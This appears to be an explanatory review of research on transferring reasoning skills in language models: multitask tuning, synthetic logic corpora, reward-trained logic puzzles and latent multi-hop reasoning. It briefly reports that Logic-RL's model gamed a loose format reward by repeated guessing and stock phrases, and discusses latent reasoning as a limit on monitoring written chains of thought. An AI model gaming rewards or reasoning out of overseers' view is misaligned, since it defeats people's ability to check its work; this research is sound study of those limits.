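In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and Dai (2021) tuned a model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 datasets and called the result FLAN. To test it on kinds of task it had not been trained on, they sorted the datasets into clusters and held out the whole cluster they were testing, as Google's *Introducing FLAN* (2021) explains. For the NLI tests (RTE, CB and the three rounds of ANLI), FLAN therefore had no NLI training. With no examples in its prompt, it still beat GPT-3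 by a large margin on ANLI and RTE, even when GPT-3 was given examples.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports a similar result with a better control. T0, a model trained on many prompted tasks but not on NLI, outperformed GPT-3 on every NLI dataset. The model T0 started from did not, even with the same prompts, so the multitask training must have caused the improvement.

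T0 and FLAN may have learned something about relating two texts from other tasks, such as reading comprehension. Or they may have learned mainly to follow an instruction and choose one of the given answers. The second possibility fits what Madaan and colleagues found with base models, whose NLI scores rose a lot when the prompt included one example.

These tests also reverse the question studied in STILTs, showing that training on other tasks helps with NLI but not that training on NLI helps with other tasks. Wei and colleagues found that the number of datasets, the size of the model and the wording of tasks as instructions all mattered, and none of these factors is specific to entailment.

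### A corpus designed from formal logic

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, tried to teach models inference without the world knowledge and writers' habits that come with NLI data. They fine-tuned large models on computer-generated proofs, a method they call Additional Logic Training. Their corpus, FLD×2, extends FLD, introduced in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (2023). That paper found that training on FLD improved deduction in language models but was not enough for some aspects of it.

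The first of FLD×2's four design principles is to use invented facts. Suppose a model is trained on an example with two premises, "the Earth orbits the Sun" and "if the Earth orbits the Sun, then it has four seasons", and the conclusion "the Earth has four seasons". The model could learn the general rule that G follows from F and "if F, then G". It could equally learn a rule that applies only to sentences about the Earth, since the example fits both. People tend to prefer the general rule because it is simpler, but a model may not. The generator therefore fills F and G with random content from a vocabulary of about 100,000 words. Cheng and colleagues used false but valid inferences for a related reason.

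The second principle is to include examples where the facts don't support a conclusion. If the rule is "if F and G, then H" and the facts state only F, H is unproved. In preliminary experiments, models trained only on successful proofs often concluded H anyway. FLD×2 therefore has up to 20 distractors per problem, many of them near misses of this kind. Each problem has one of three answers, "proved", "disproved" or "unknown", in equal proportions. These correspond closely to the three NLI labels, whereas RuleTaker treats anything unproved as false.

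The third principle is to vary the rules and the length of the proofs. Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that a small set of basic rules is enough to derive every valid inference in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some". FLD×2 includes such a set, since no corpus can list the infinitely many valid forms of inference. It also includes common derived rules, such as the one that turns "if F, then G" into "if not G, then not F", because models struggle with the long chains needed to derive them. FLD×2 has about 50 rules, compared with two in RuleTaker, and its proofs have one to eight steps.

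The last principle is to vary the wording. "If F, then G" can also appear as "F leads to G" or "F results in G", and nesting the templates gives dozens of versions of each formula.

Morishita and colleagues illustrate the result with a problem about imaginary stars. Reworded slightly, its four facts are:

1. If the existence of Foo stars implies the existence of Haz stars, there are Jaz stars.
2. If there are Foo stars, there are Gaz stars, and if there are Gaz stars, there are Haz stars.
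3. If there are both Foo stars and Kax stars, there are Jaz stars.
4. If there are Haz stars, there are Gaz stars.

The model has to prove that there are Jaz stars.

| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are Foo stars | Temporary assumption |
| 2 | There are Gaz stars | Step 1 and fact 2 |
| 3 | There are Haz stars | Step 2 and fact 2 |
| 4 | If there are Foo stars, there are Haz stars | Steps 1 to 3, with the assumption dropped |
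| 5 | There are Jaz stars | Step 4 and fact 1 |

Facts 3 and 4 are distractors. Nothing establishes that Foo stars or Kax stars exist, so Fact 3 doesn't provide the quicker route it seems to. The proof doesn't establish it either, because it only assumes that Foo stars exist in order to find out what would follow. RuleTaker's proofs never require such an assumption, because they only apply stated rules to known facts.

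### What logic training did for Llama 3.1

The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 100,000 of these problems. One pass through the problems took 390 updates and covered about 100 million tokens (words and word pieces), while pretraining had covered more than 15 trillion. They computed the loss only on the proof and the answer, so that the models would not learn to produce invented facts.

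Morishita and colleagues also used an optimiser called Recall Adam, which penalises large changes from the pretrained weights. Its importance is clearest with PARARULE-Plus, an older corpus similar to RuleTaker. The smaller Llama averaged 47.9 on 31 benchmarks before any logic training. After training on PARARULE-Plus, it averaged 48.1 with Recall Adam and 43.5 without it. They think that without Recall Adam, the invented facts displace real ones.

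The table gives some results for the larger Llama before and after training on FLD×2. The prompts included examples, usually five.

| Area | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | RobustLR | 49.6 | 81.6 |
| Logic | LogicNLI | 34.9 | 50.9 |
| Logic | AbductionRules | 84.0 | 95.7 |
| Logic | FOLIO | 58.9 | 66.7 |
| Logic | LogiQA | 64.3 | 69.4 |
| Logic | ART | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| Coding | HumanEval | 32.3 | 42.6 |
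| Coding | MBPP | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 80.9 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 23.7 | 24.4 |
| NLI | HELP | 45.8 | 51.3 |
| NLI | RTE | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| NLI | MNLI | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| NLI | SNLI | 82.6 | 82.3 |

The largest gains are on tests that resemble the training data. A typical LogicNLI problem gives the facts that Rhett is lazy and not modest, along with a rule about people who are modest or not confused, and the model must decide whether Rhett is confused. The gain of almost eight points on FOLIO is better evidence of a general skill, because FOLIO's problems use more natural sentences on topics from Wikipedia.

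AbductionRules and ART both involve working backwards from an observation to a premise that would explain it, such as inferring a burglar from a broken window and a ransacked room. Training on deduction improved scores on AbductionRules, which supplies artificial rules to reason with, but scores on ART, which depends on everyday knowledge, hardly changed. The researchers were surprised that training on deduction helped with this kind of reasoning.

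The training raised all five coding scores by two to ten points. The largest gain was on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, so it amounts to about 17 problems. In mathematics, the training helped with the school word problems in GSM8K but made almost no difference on the harder competition problems in MATH.

The smaller Llama improved more on NLI than the larger one, gaining an average of 5.3 points across the four tests compared with 2.4. Its score rose from 68.1 to 75.3 on MNLI and from 74.6 to 83.1 on RTE. Some of the improvement may reflect better use of the three labels, which the models also practise on the logic problems. Model size made less difference on the logic tests, where the two models gained 9.4 and 8.7 points.

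Morishita and colleagues argue that the trained models combine their new logical skill with knowledge from pretraining. In one of their SNLI examples, the premise is that an Indian woman is dancing with her partner, and the hypothesis is that a woman is moving. The larger Llama answered neutral before the training and entailment afterwards, which requires knowing that dancing is a kind of moving. However, its overall SNLI score fell slightly, so it must have lost about as many correct answers as it gained. Individual successes therefore don't show that the model became better at supplying such facts.

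On tests of commonsense and science, the gains were at most about two points. Llama still failed, for instance, on a question asking which of four features matters least to a beaver building a home in water. There is a plausible reason why each feature matters, including waterproof fur and sharp teeth, so the model has to compare the reasons instead of following one to its conclusion.

### New ability or easier access to an old one

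The size of the improvement also depends on how much help the prompt gives. The table shows the larger Llama's scores on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test | Prompt | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Written steps, no examples | 65.4 | 73.0 | 7.6 |
| GSM8K | Written steps, five examples | 75.2 | 80.4 | 5.2 |
| GSM8K | Standard format, five examples | 80.9 | 83.3 | 2.4 |
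| BIG-Bench Hard | Written steps, no examples | 50.1 | 60.8 | 10.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Written steps, three examples | 82.1 | 83.6 | 1.5 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, the gain is nearly 11 points when the prompt has no examples and 1.5 points when it has three. The original model with examples did far better than the trained model without them. So most of the improvement on this test is in answering well without examples, which is useful but isn't a new ability to reason.

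The gains on FOLIO and LogicNLI, however, remained when the prompt contained five examples. Not all training on logic problems has this effect. After training on PARARULE-Plus, the larger Llama still scored 50.1 on BIG-Bench Hard without examples, although the researchers used the same optimiser and number of problems as for FLD×2. This comparison also controls for extra training in general, and it suggests that the content of FLD×2 mattered.

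### Which principle mattered most

To find out which design features were responsible, the researchers trained the smaller Llama on versions of FLD×2 that each lacked one of them.

| Training data | Logic | NLI | Coding | All 31 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logic training | 42.8 | 65.4 | 35.4 | 47.9 |
| Full FLD×2 | 52.2 | 70.7 | 38.0 | 52.0 |
| Vocabulary of only 100 words | 52.2 | 70.0 | 39.2 | 51.4 |
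| No distractors | 49.9 | 71.1 | 38.1 | 50.6 |
| Only two rules | 50.4 | 69.5 | 38.3 | 50.7 |
| Only one-step proofs | 51.5 | 69.6 | 38.7 | 51.1 |
| One wording per formula | 52.2 | 70.3 | 38.4 | 51.3 |

Removing the distractors lowered the logic score most, by 2.3 points, followed by cutting the number of rules. Reducing the vocabulary or the variety of wording left the logic score unchanged, and every reduced version had a slightly higher coding score than the full one. Morishita and colleagues' claim that every principle is indispensable is therefore too strong. However, random combinations of 100 words are still invented facts, so the small-vocabulary version doesn't test the value of using invented facts.

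Practice with long proofs also contributed little. A model trained only on single steps kept 8.7 of the 9.4 points gained on the logic tests. This suggests that the training mainly improved the model's ability to tell whether one step is valid, including when to reject a conclusion. The model may already have been able to connect several steps.

Older corpora also supplied much of the benefit. The larger Llama averaged 60.0 across all benchmarks before this training, 62.7 after RuleTaker, 64.2 after FLD and 64.4 after FLD×2. The researchers left the training corpora out of their tests because models can pick up statistical clues from generated problems, as happened with SimpleLogic. Such clues don't easily explain the gains on coding, since counting the rules in a problem would not help a model write a program.

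### Rewarding answers to logic puzzles

Training on FLD×2 shows the model a correct proof and makes the words of that proof more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own reasoning, and a program rewards it based on the result. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

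In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave. Both halves of his statement would then be false, making the whole statement true, but a knave can't say anything true. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. A program generated all the puzzles, each with exactly one solution, so it could check every answer automatically.

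The reward has two parts, one for format and one for correctness. The model gains 1 point for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places and loses 1 otherwise. A correct answer adds 2 points, a wrong one subtracts 1.5, and a missing or unreadable one subtracts 2. The researchers tightened the format rules because early versions were so loose that the model learned to guess repeatedly, put its reasoning in the wrong place or write a stock phrase instead of reasoning.

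Researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles involving three to seven people. Its average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight people, more than in any training puzzle, it rose from 1% to 67%. Random guessing would solve only one in 256 of these eight-person puzzles, so the model had learned a method that extends to larger puzzles.

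The model also improved on two American mathematics competitions, by 125% on the AIME and 38% on the easier AMC. These are relative gains, and a rise from 4% to 9% correct would count as 125%, so it is hard to tell from them how many problems the model could solve. Still, both scores rose even though the training contained no mathematics problems.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the model developed abstract ways of solving problems. They point out that it began to check its work and try alternatives, although no training example showed it how. But the model had another source of such habits besides the training puzzles, which was the large amount of text used in pretraining. Some of these behaviours were present by the tenth update, which is very early to have learned them from rewards. Words such as "check" and "verify" then became gradually more frequent, with no sudden jump.

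The model's answers also grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 over the first thousand updates. Longer reasoning could help with competition mathematics even if the model learned no logic that transfers to it. A fairer test would check whether the original model solves the same problems when it can write equally long answers or make many attempts at each problem.

A comparison with Vompa and Tammet's small models supports the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning did little for these models on unfamiliar SimpleLogic problems, and they had no broad pretraining for it to build on. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be conclusive, but together they suggest that rewards work largely by strengthening methods a model can already produce.

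### Training on what people imply

Other researchers have kept the NLI format and tried to improve the examples. *Entailed Between the Lines* finds few implied entailments in SNLI and MNLI and introduces a dataset of them called INLI. In one example, Diane asks Sophie if she wants to go to a party, and Sophie replies that she is too tired. An explicit entailment is that Sophie claims to be tired, while an implied one is that she would rather not go, which depends on understanding her reply as a refusal.

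INLI has 10,000 premises with four hypotheses each. The language model Gemini-Pro wrote the premises and implied hypotheses from indirect answers and social norms in four existing datasets. It then edited each implied hypothesis to make an explicit, a neutral and a contradictory one, and paraphrased most of the hypotheses to remove telltale wording. A model given only the hypothesis did about as well on INLI as on other NLI datasets, which is only mildly reassuring because such models do well on SNLI.

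After fine-tuning on MNLI, the language model T5-XXL recognised 96.5% of INLI's explicit entailments but only 52.8% of the implied ones. Training on SNLI gave almost the same result. After training on INLI itself, T5-XXL recognised 88.5% of the implied entailments. GPT-4o, now an old model, recognised 60.8% of them with eight examples in its prompt.

The next table shows results for models trained on standard NLI data and then on INLI, with INLI's two kinds of entailment merged into one label.

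| Test | Standard NLI training | With INLI added |
|---|---|---|
| INLI | 77.8% | 90.9% |
| SNLI | 93.4% | 92.1% |
| MNLI | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| ANLI | 72.5% | 73.4% |
| WANLI | 82.5% | 82.2% |

The extra training taught the models to recognise implied meanings without much lowering their scores on other NLI tests, but it didn't noticeably raise those scores either. There was some transfer within INLI. A model trained only on the conversations scored 69.5% on the descriptions of social situations, and one trained only on the situations scored 79.6% on the conversations. Both scored above 91% on the kind of example they were trained on. Gemini-Pro wrote both kinds, so the transfer may depend partly on its style. The experiments used only NLI tests, so they don't show whether INLI helps with anything else.

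### Adding written explanations to the labels

Adding a written explanation, or *rationale*, to each label might also discourage shortcuts. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*. They collected 34 Chinese-language datasets covering 11 types of task and had a large commercial model write about 250,000 rationales, giving it the correct label each time. They then trained Qwen1.5 models of several sizes.

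The simplest methods made the models worse. The table gives average accuracy on five types of task the models had trained on, including reading comprehension and judging a writer's stance. In the second row, the model wrote its rationale before answering; in the other rows, it gave the label directly.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
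| Rationale, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then rationale | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Label and rationale with separate losses | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

The researchers trace the problem to the loss. Training usually averages the loss over every token, and a rationale is much longer than a label. If the label has two tokens and the rationale 98, the label contributes only 2% of the terms in the average, so the model has little reason to get it right. Their solution is to average the two parts separately and add them:

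L = (1/T_label) Σ ℓ_label + (1/T_rationale) Σ ℓ_rationale

Here *T* is the number of tokens in each part and ℓ is the loss on one token. This method was the only one that beat training on labels alone at every model size, although its advantage fell from 3.6 points for the smallest model to 0.4 for the largest.

Writing a rationale before answering often hurt the trained models' performance too. Most of these errors that the researchers examined came from misunderstanding part of the text, not from faulty logic. The answer to these tasks often depends on one key phrase, and a model that comments on the whole passage has more chances to misread something.

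Shi and colleagues also tested the models on types of task held out from training. These are the results for the model with seven billion parameters:

| Held-out task | Original model | Trained on labels | Trained on labels and rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 72.2 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| Stance | 71.5 | 87.0 | 89.4 |
| Chinese linguistics | 37.0 | 52.4 | 53.2 |
| Reading comprehension with commonsense | 67.3 | 72.6 | 73.1 |

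Training on other tasks helped with every new one, but most of the improvement came from the labels alone. Rationales added another 0.5 to 2.4 points. They helped the smallest model more, raising its reading comprehension score from 28.2 with labels alone to 39.4. The gains therefore extend to tasks outside the training data, though only to other kinds of language understanding. The researchers don't report separate results for NLI, so we can't tell from their study whether explaining entailments is more useful than explaining something else, such as the topic of an article.

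None of these experiments isolates what SNLI or MNLI adds to a current large model. The FLAN model tested on NLI was deliberately trained without such data, the INLI experiments tested only NLI, and the study of rationales mixed many tasks. Measuring that effect would require training two copies of the same model, one with NLI examples and one with an equal amount of other data in their place, and comparing them on tasks other than NLI.

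## Two-hop questions answered without written steps

Leap-of-Thought's questions state a rule and leave one fact implicit. In a harder test, both facts are implicit and the model must answer without writing any steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model has to recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the 1984 Games. The year is the *bridge entity*, the unmentioned item that links the two facts.

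A model that can write out its reasoning can first write "1984" and then look up one fact about that year, which is now in its input. Otherwise it has to combine the facts inside the network, which is called *latent reasoning*. On the questions from Yang and colleagues for which it knew both facts, GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) answered 92.8% correctly with written steps and 7.6% without. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) explains that this gap matters for safety because reading a model's written reasoning is a reliable way to oversee it only if the model can't do the same reasoning without writing it down.

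### Right answers without the bridge

A model can answer the Olympics question without using the year 1984. Johansson is American, so her name often appears in the same texts as "United States", and the model may associate the two. The United States is also a common answer to questions about countries, so a model might guess it from the question's wording alone.

Such shortcuts affected earlier tests. Yang and colleagues checked Compositional Celebrities, an older two-hop dataset, against Dolma, a public collection of training text. They found that the celebrity and the answer appear together at least once in Dolma for 85% of the questions, including all questions about the capital of a celebrity's country.

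SOCRATES, a cleaner test, started with about 100,000 questions generated from Wikidata. A search of 4.8 billion documents then removed every question whose starting entity and answer appeared in the same document, which left 7,232. Companies don't publish their training data, so this search only approximates a check of what their models were trained on.

Two further checks depended on the model being tested. Yang and colleagues replaced the name with a phrase such as "the person" and excluded a question if the model still got it right. They also excluded responses that mentioned the bridge entity or listed several possible answers. From the remaining questions they calculated a model's *latent composability*:

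latent composability = two-hop questions answered correctly / two-hop questions for which the model knows both facts

| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Bridge entity is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Bridge entity is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

One country question asks for the national anthem of the country a certain university is in. A typical year question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. Years are the bridge in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and countries in only 166, so the overall scores almost entirely reflect the year questions. With equal numbers of year and country questions, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. A single score for latent reasoning is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kinds of question it covers.

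Yang and colleagues suspect that training texts more often state facts about the same country together, or already combine them. They also looked for the bridge entity inside Mistral 7B by copying the model's internal activity into another prompt and reading what it then wrote. Countries appeared in this output more often than years, so the model seems to complete the first lookup more often when the bridge is a country.

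Without the precautions against shortcuts, composability was about three times as high. Some of the successes that remained with the precautions in place are hard to explain as shortcuts. The developers of the open model OLMo 7B published its training data in order, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that the starting entity and answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. They found 110 questions for which OLMo could recall both facts at some point in training and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and for 12 of those it had learned both facts first.

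### Joining invented facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown training data by inventing the facts, which form 693 chains of three names. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on all the single facts, each worded in 30 ways. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both directly and with written steps, so that the models could practise joining facts. They then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 chains.

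All four models learned the single facts and did well on the test when they wrote out their steps, but they stayed at chance when they had to answer directly. Llama and Qwen gave the correct city about the same probability as a random city from the other test answers.

A possible cause is the order in which a network stores facts. Information passes through a transformer's layers once for each word it produces, so the network has to find Hay before the layer where it looks up Hay's birthplace. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, they would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training only the lower layers of Llama on marriages and only higher ones on birthplaces, but accuracy on direct answers stayed at chance.

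They also rewarded Llama during training for representing the bridge entity in its tenth layer. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its direct answers again didn't improve.

The results were better when the model met the facts in other ways:

| How the model got the two facts | Models tested | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | All four | Chance |
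| Both invented, in the same training document | Llama 3 8B | Above chance |
| Both invented, stated in the prompt | Llama 3 8B | Above chance |
| One invented, one from pretraining | Llama 3 8B | About 20% |

Answering two-hop questions correctly is weak evidence of reasoning when both facts appear in the same document. If a sentence about Russ and Hay always comes just before one about Hay and Showing, the model can learn to connect Russ with Showing directly. Accuracy fell when the researchers put facts about three other chains between the two sentences, and it fell to chance when they put facts about ten chains there.

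The last row is much stronger evidence. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama invented facts about fictional people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked for real facts about the bridge entity, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. Nadia doesn't exist, so Llama could not have seen her name with the creator's. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored about 65% if it had always combined the facts it knew. It scored 20%, which suggests that it succeeded on roughly three in ten of the questions for which it knew both facts.

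Balesni and colleagues suggest that the network has to use the bridge entity in two ways. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains it to produce the word "Hay", while learning where Hay was born trains it to recall the birthplace when it reads that word. The internal vector that works for producing the word may not work for recalling the birthplace. They couldn't explain why the problem was less severe when one fact came from pretraining.

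### Which facts a small transformer can join

Researchers can examine this more closely in small networks trained from scratch, where they control every example. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) describes small transformers that learn to join facts through *grokking*, in which a network starts to get new examples right long after it has fitted its training data. According to Balesni and colleagues, this skill did not extend to out-of-distribution examples.

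Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used a similar set-up to find out where the skill stops and why. They used arbitrary symbols for 2,000 entities and 200 relations, gave each entity 20 random facts, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts. The training data also included 273,600 two-hop examples built from 38,000 *practised* facts, each of which served as the second hop about seven times on average. The other 2,000 facts were *isolated* and appeared in training only by themselves.

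The table shows accuracy on new two-hop questions. The looped transformer is the researchers' remedy.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Almost 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% | 84% |

The standard transformer could recall the isolated facts and use them as the first hop, but not as the second. This was still true after 3.5 million training updates.

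The same pattern may explain the results with invented facts. In the test that all four models failed, the second fact, such as Hay's birthplace, had never served as a second hop. Facts about well-known programming languages probably have served as one, since ordinary text contains many phrases like "the creator of the language she used". Balesni and colleagues didn't search Llama's pretraining text for such phrases, so this explanation is a guess.

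### The second lookup happens in different layers

In Zhang and colleagues' format, the question about Russ would have three symbols: Russ, spouse and birthplace. The trained network answers in two stages:

1. In layers 1 to 5, at the position of "spouse", it finds Hay.
2. In layers 6 to 8, at the position of "birthplace", it takes Hay from the earlier position and looks up Showing.

The researchers identified these stages with the *logit lens*, which converts a layer's internal vector into word probabilities as though that layer were the last. By layer 5, the bridge entity had a high probability at the position of the first relation. After layer 5, the final answer's probability started to rise at the position of the second relation.

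They then replaced the network's layer-5 vector for a bridge entity with one for the same entity taken from a different fact. In the example, this would mean replacing the vector for Hay found through Russ with one found through, say, an employer. Early in training, the replacement usually led to a wrong answer, so the network was representing Hay differently in each context. Later, it made little difference to the answer. Replacements from practised facts began to work at about the time the network learned to join two practised facts. Those from isolated facts began to work later, as the network learned to use those facts for the first hop.

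The network retrieves single facts differently. When the input is "Hay, birthplace", it finds Showing in its lower layers, and the upper layers only pass it to the output. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by stopping the relation's position from reading the entity's position. Doing so in the lower layers sharply reduced accuracy on single facts, but doing so in layers 6 to 8 had little effect. For two-hop questions, stopping the second relation's position from reading the first relation's position in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

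An isolated fact about Hay's birthplace is therefore available only in the lower layers, but in a two-hop question the network doesn't identify Hay until layer 5, which is too late to use those layers. The upper layers can look up only facts that appeared as a second hop in training, so the network in effect has to learn a fact twice to use it in both the lower and upper layers.

This may also explain why forcing the storage order didn't help Llama. Balesni and colleagues trained higher layers on birthplaces, but always with the word "Hay" written in the input. Those layers may have learned to start from the written word rather than from the vector that the first lookup produces.

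### Using the same layers twice

If the upper layers haven't learned the isolated facts, they can be trained on them. Zhang and colleagues fed the vectors for an entity and a relation directly into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the answer. This greatly improved accuracy on questions with an isolated second fact, even though the extra training contained no two-hop examples. However, the method needs an additional training stage that covers all the isolated facts.

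The looped transformer avoids this by giving the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four. The same four-layer block therefore runs twice, so a fact stored in it is available for either hop.

This works only if the vector for Hay that the first pass produces resembles the vector for Hay as an ordinary input. Sharing weights encourages this similarity, because the same layers process both. Zhang and colleagues compared the layer-5 vector for a bridge entity with the layer-1 vector for the same entity as an ordinary input. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.81 in the looped network and about zero in the standard one.

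The remedy also worked on two-hop questions in ordinary language, built from Wikidata. A looped GPT-2-style network scored 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both were. A Llama-style network scored 74% and 62%. These scores are lower than those on symbols but far above the standard transformer's near-zero scores on symbols. The size of the gain also depends on the set-up. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report about 60% accuracy for a looped network with two isolated facts, and a looped network with only four layers reached about 10%.

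All these networks are tiny, and large pretrained models may not work through a question in the same order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for bridge entities and answers inside GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions about real facts with two to four hops. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared in an earlier layer than the answer, as in Zhang and colleagues' account. With more hops, the order sometimes reversed. On four-hop questions in Llama, the final answer could be read from the last word of the question at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity could be read from the name the question starts from at layer 5.6.

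Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall several likely answers from the wording of the question and later layers select among them. They compare this early recall to intuition, but it could also be a shortcut of the kind SOCRATES is meant to exclude. When Llama could recall all the single facts, it answered 59% of the two-hop questions correctly and 41% of both the three-hop and the four-hop questions. If it had worked through every hop, it should have done worse on four-hop questions than on three-hop ones.

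### How much practice each extra hop needs

Even when training works, it needs many examples. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The networks learned to answer without written steps, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops. If each extra hop multiplied the requirement by ten, to use an invented figure, four-hop questions would need 100 times as many examples as two-hop ones. Introducing the training material in a planned order, known as curriculum learning, reduced the requirement but didn't remove it.

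The number of layers a network needed grew only linearly with the number of hops, as expected if each hop has to finish before the next can start, as in the two stages that Zhang and colleagues found. Written steps avoid this limit, because each word the model writes starts a new pass through all the layers.

Too little data may also explain the failure with invented facts. Zhang and colleagues' network had about seven two-hop examples for every practised fact, while Balesni and colleagues' models had one two-hop question, in various wordings, for every two facts in the demonstrated chains. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been too little to make joining facts easier than memorising the answers.

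### From 8-billion-parameter models to Gemini 3 Pro

General pretraining doesn't reliably supply this practice either. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, nearly all of them on a trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. The two-hop test needs no stored knowledge. The prompt gives the birth years of Ann and two other people, then links each of three new people to someone in the first group by a shared birth year. For example, Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The model has to complete a sentence giving Bob's birth year without writing any steps.

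Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, and every other model was within five points of guessing. If the best models solved some questions and guessed the rest, they solved about a quarter. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated text among the statements. When the prompt stated the requested birth year directly and contained no unrelated text, all the models were at least 99% accurate, so the difficulty was in the extra hop.

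Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning examples, including two-hop questions, early in pretraining, because later training mostly sharpens skills a model already has. The 64 runs didn't test this advice, but it is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a network needs training in using a fact as a second hop.

Larger models are much better at answering multi-hop questions without written steps. A test from January 2026 links real facts that seldom appear together, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the combined answer. One three-hop question asks for the motto of the US state whose position in the order of joining the union equals the atomic number of selenium. Selenium is element 34, Kansas was the 34th state, and its motto is "Ad astra per aspera". Guessing the most common answer is correct less than 5% of the time.

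| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4, without added text | 17% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without added text | 46% | 18% |

The added text is a count from 1 to 300 after the question. It contains no information about the answer, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute before it answers. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. A model may therefore be able to do more latent reasoning when its input or output contains a lot of other text, even if none of that text shows the reasoning.

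Gemini's scores are slightly uncertain because users can't switch off its written reasoning. Any response that included reasoning counted as wrong, but Gemini could occasionally have reasoned without returning the text. Frequent hidden reasoning is unlikely because it would also have raised Gemini's scores on four-hop questions, which were near chance.

Claude Opus 4.5 did far better when the prompt supplied the facts as tables. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than three quarters of the four-hop ones. It can evidently follow a chain of lookups through its input, which Allen-Zhu's models could barely do. Recalling one stored fact and using it to find another is harder, even though Opus 4.5 recalled 99.7% of the single facts.

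All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable and probably score higher. The ability also matters for models that write out their steps. As Allen-Zhu points out, a model that can take two hops within each written step could in principle reason twice as deeply in the same number of steps, and half of the intermediate facts would never appear in its text.
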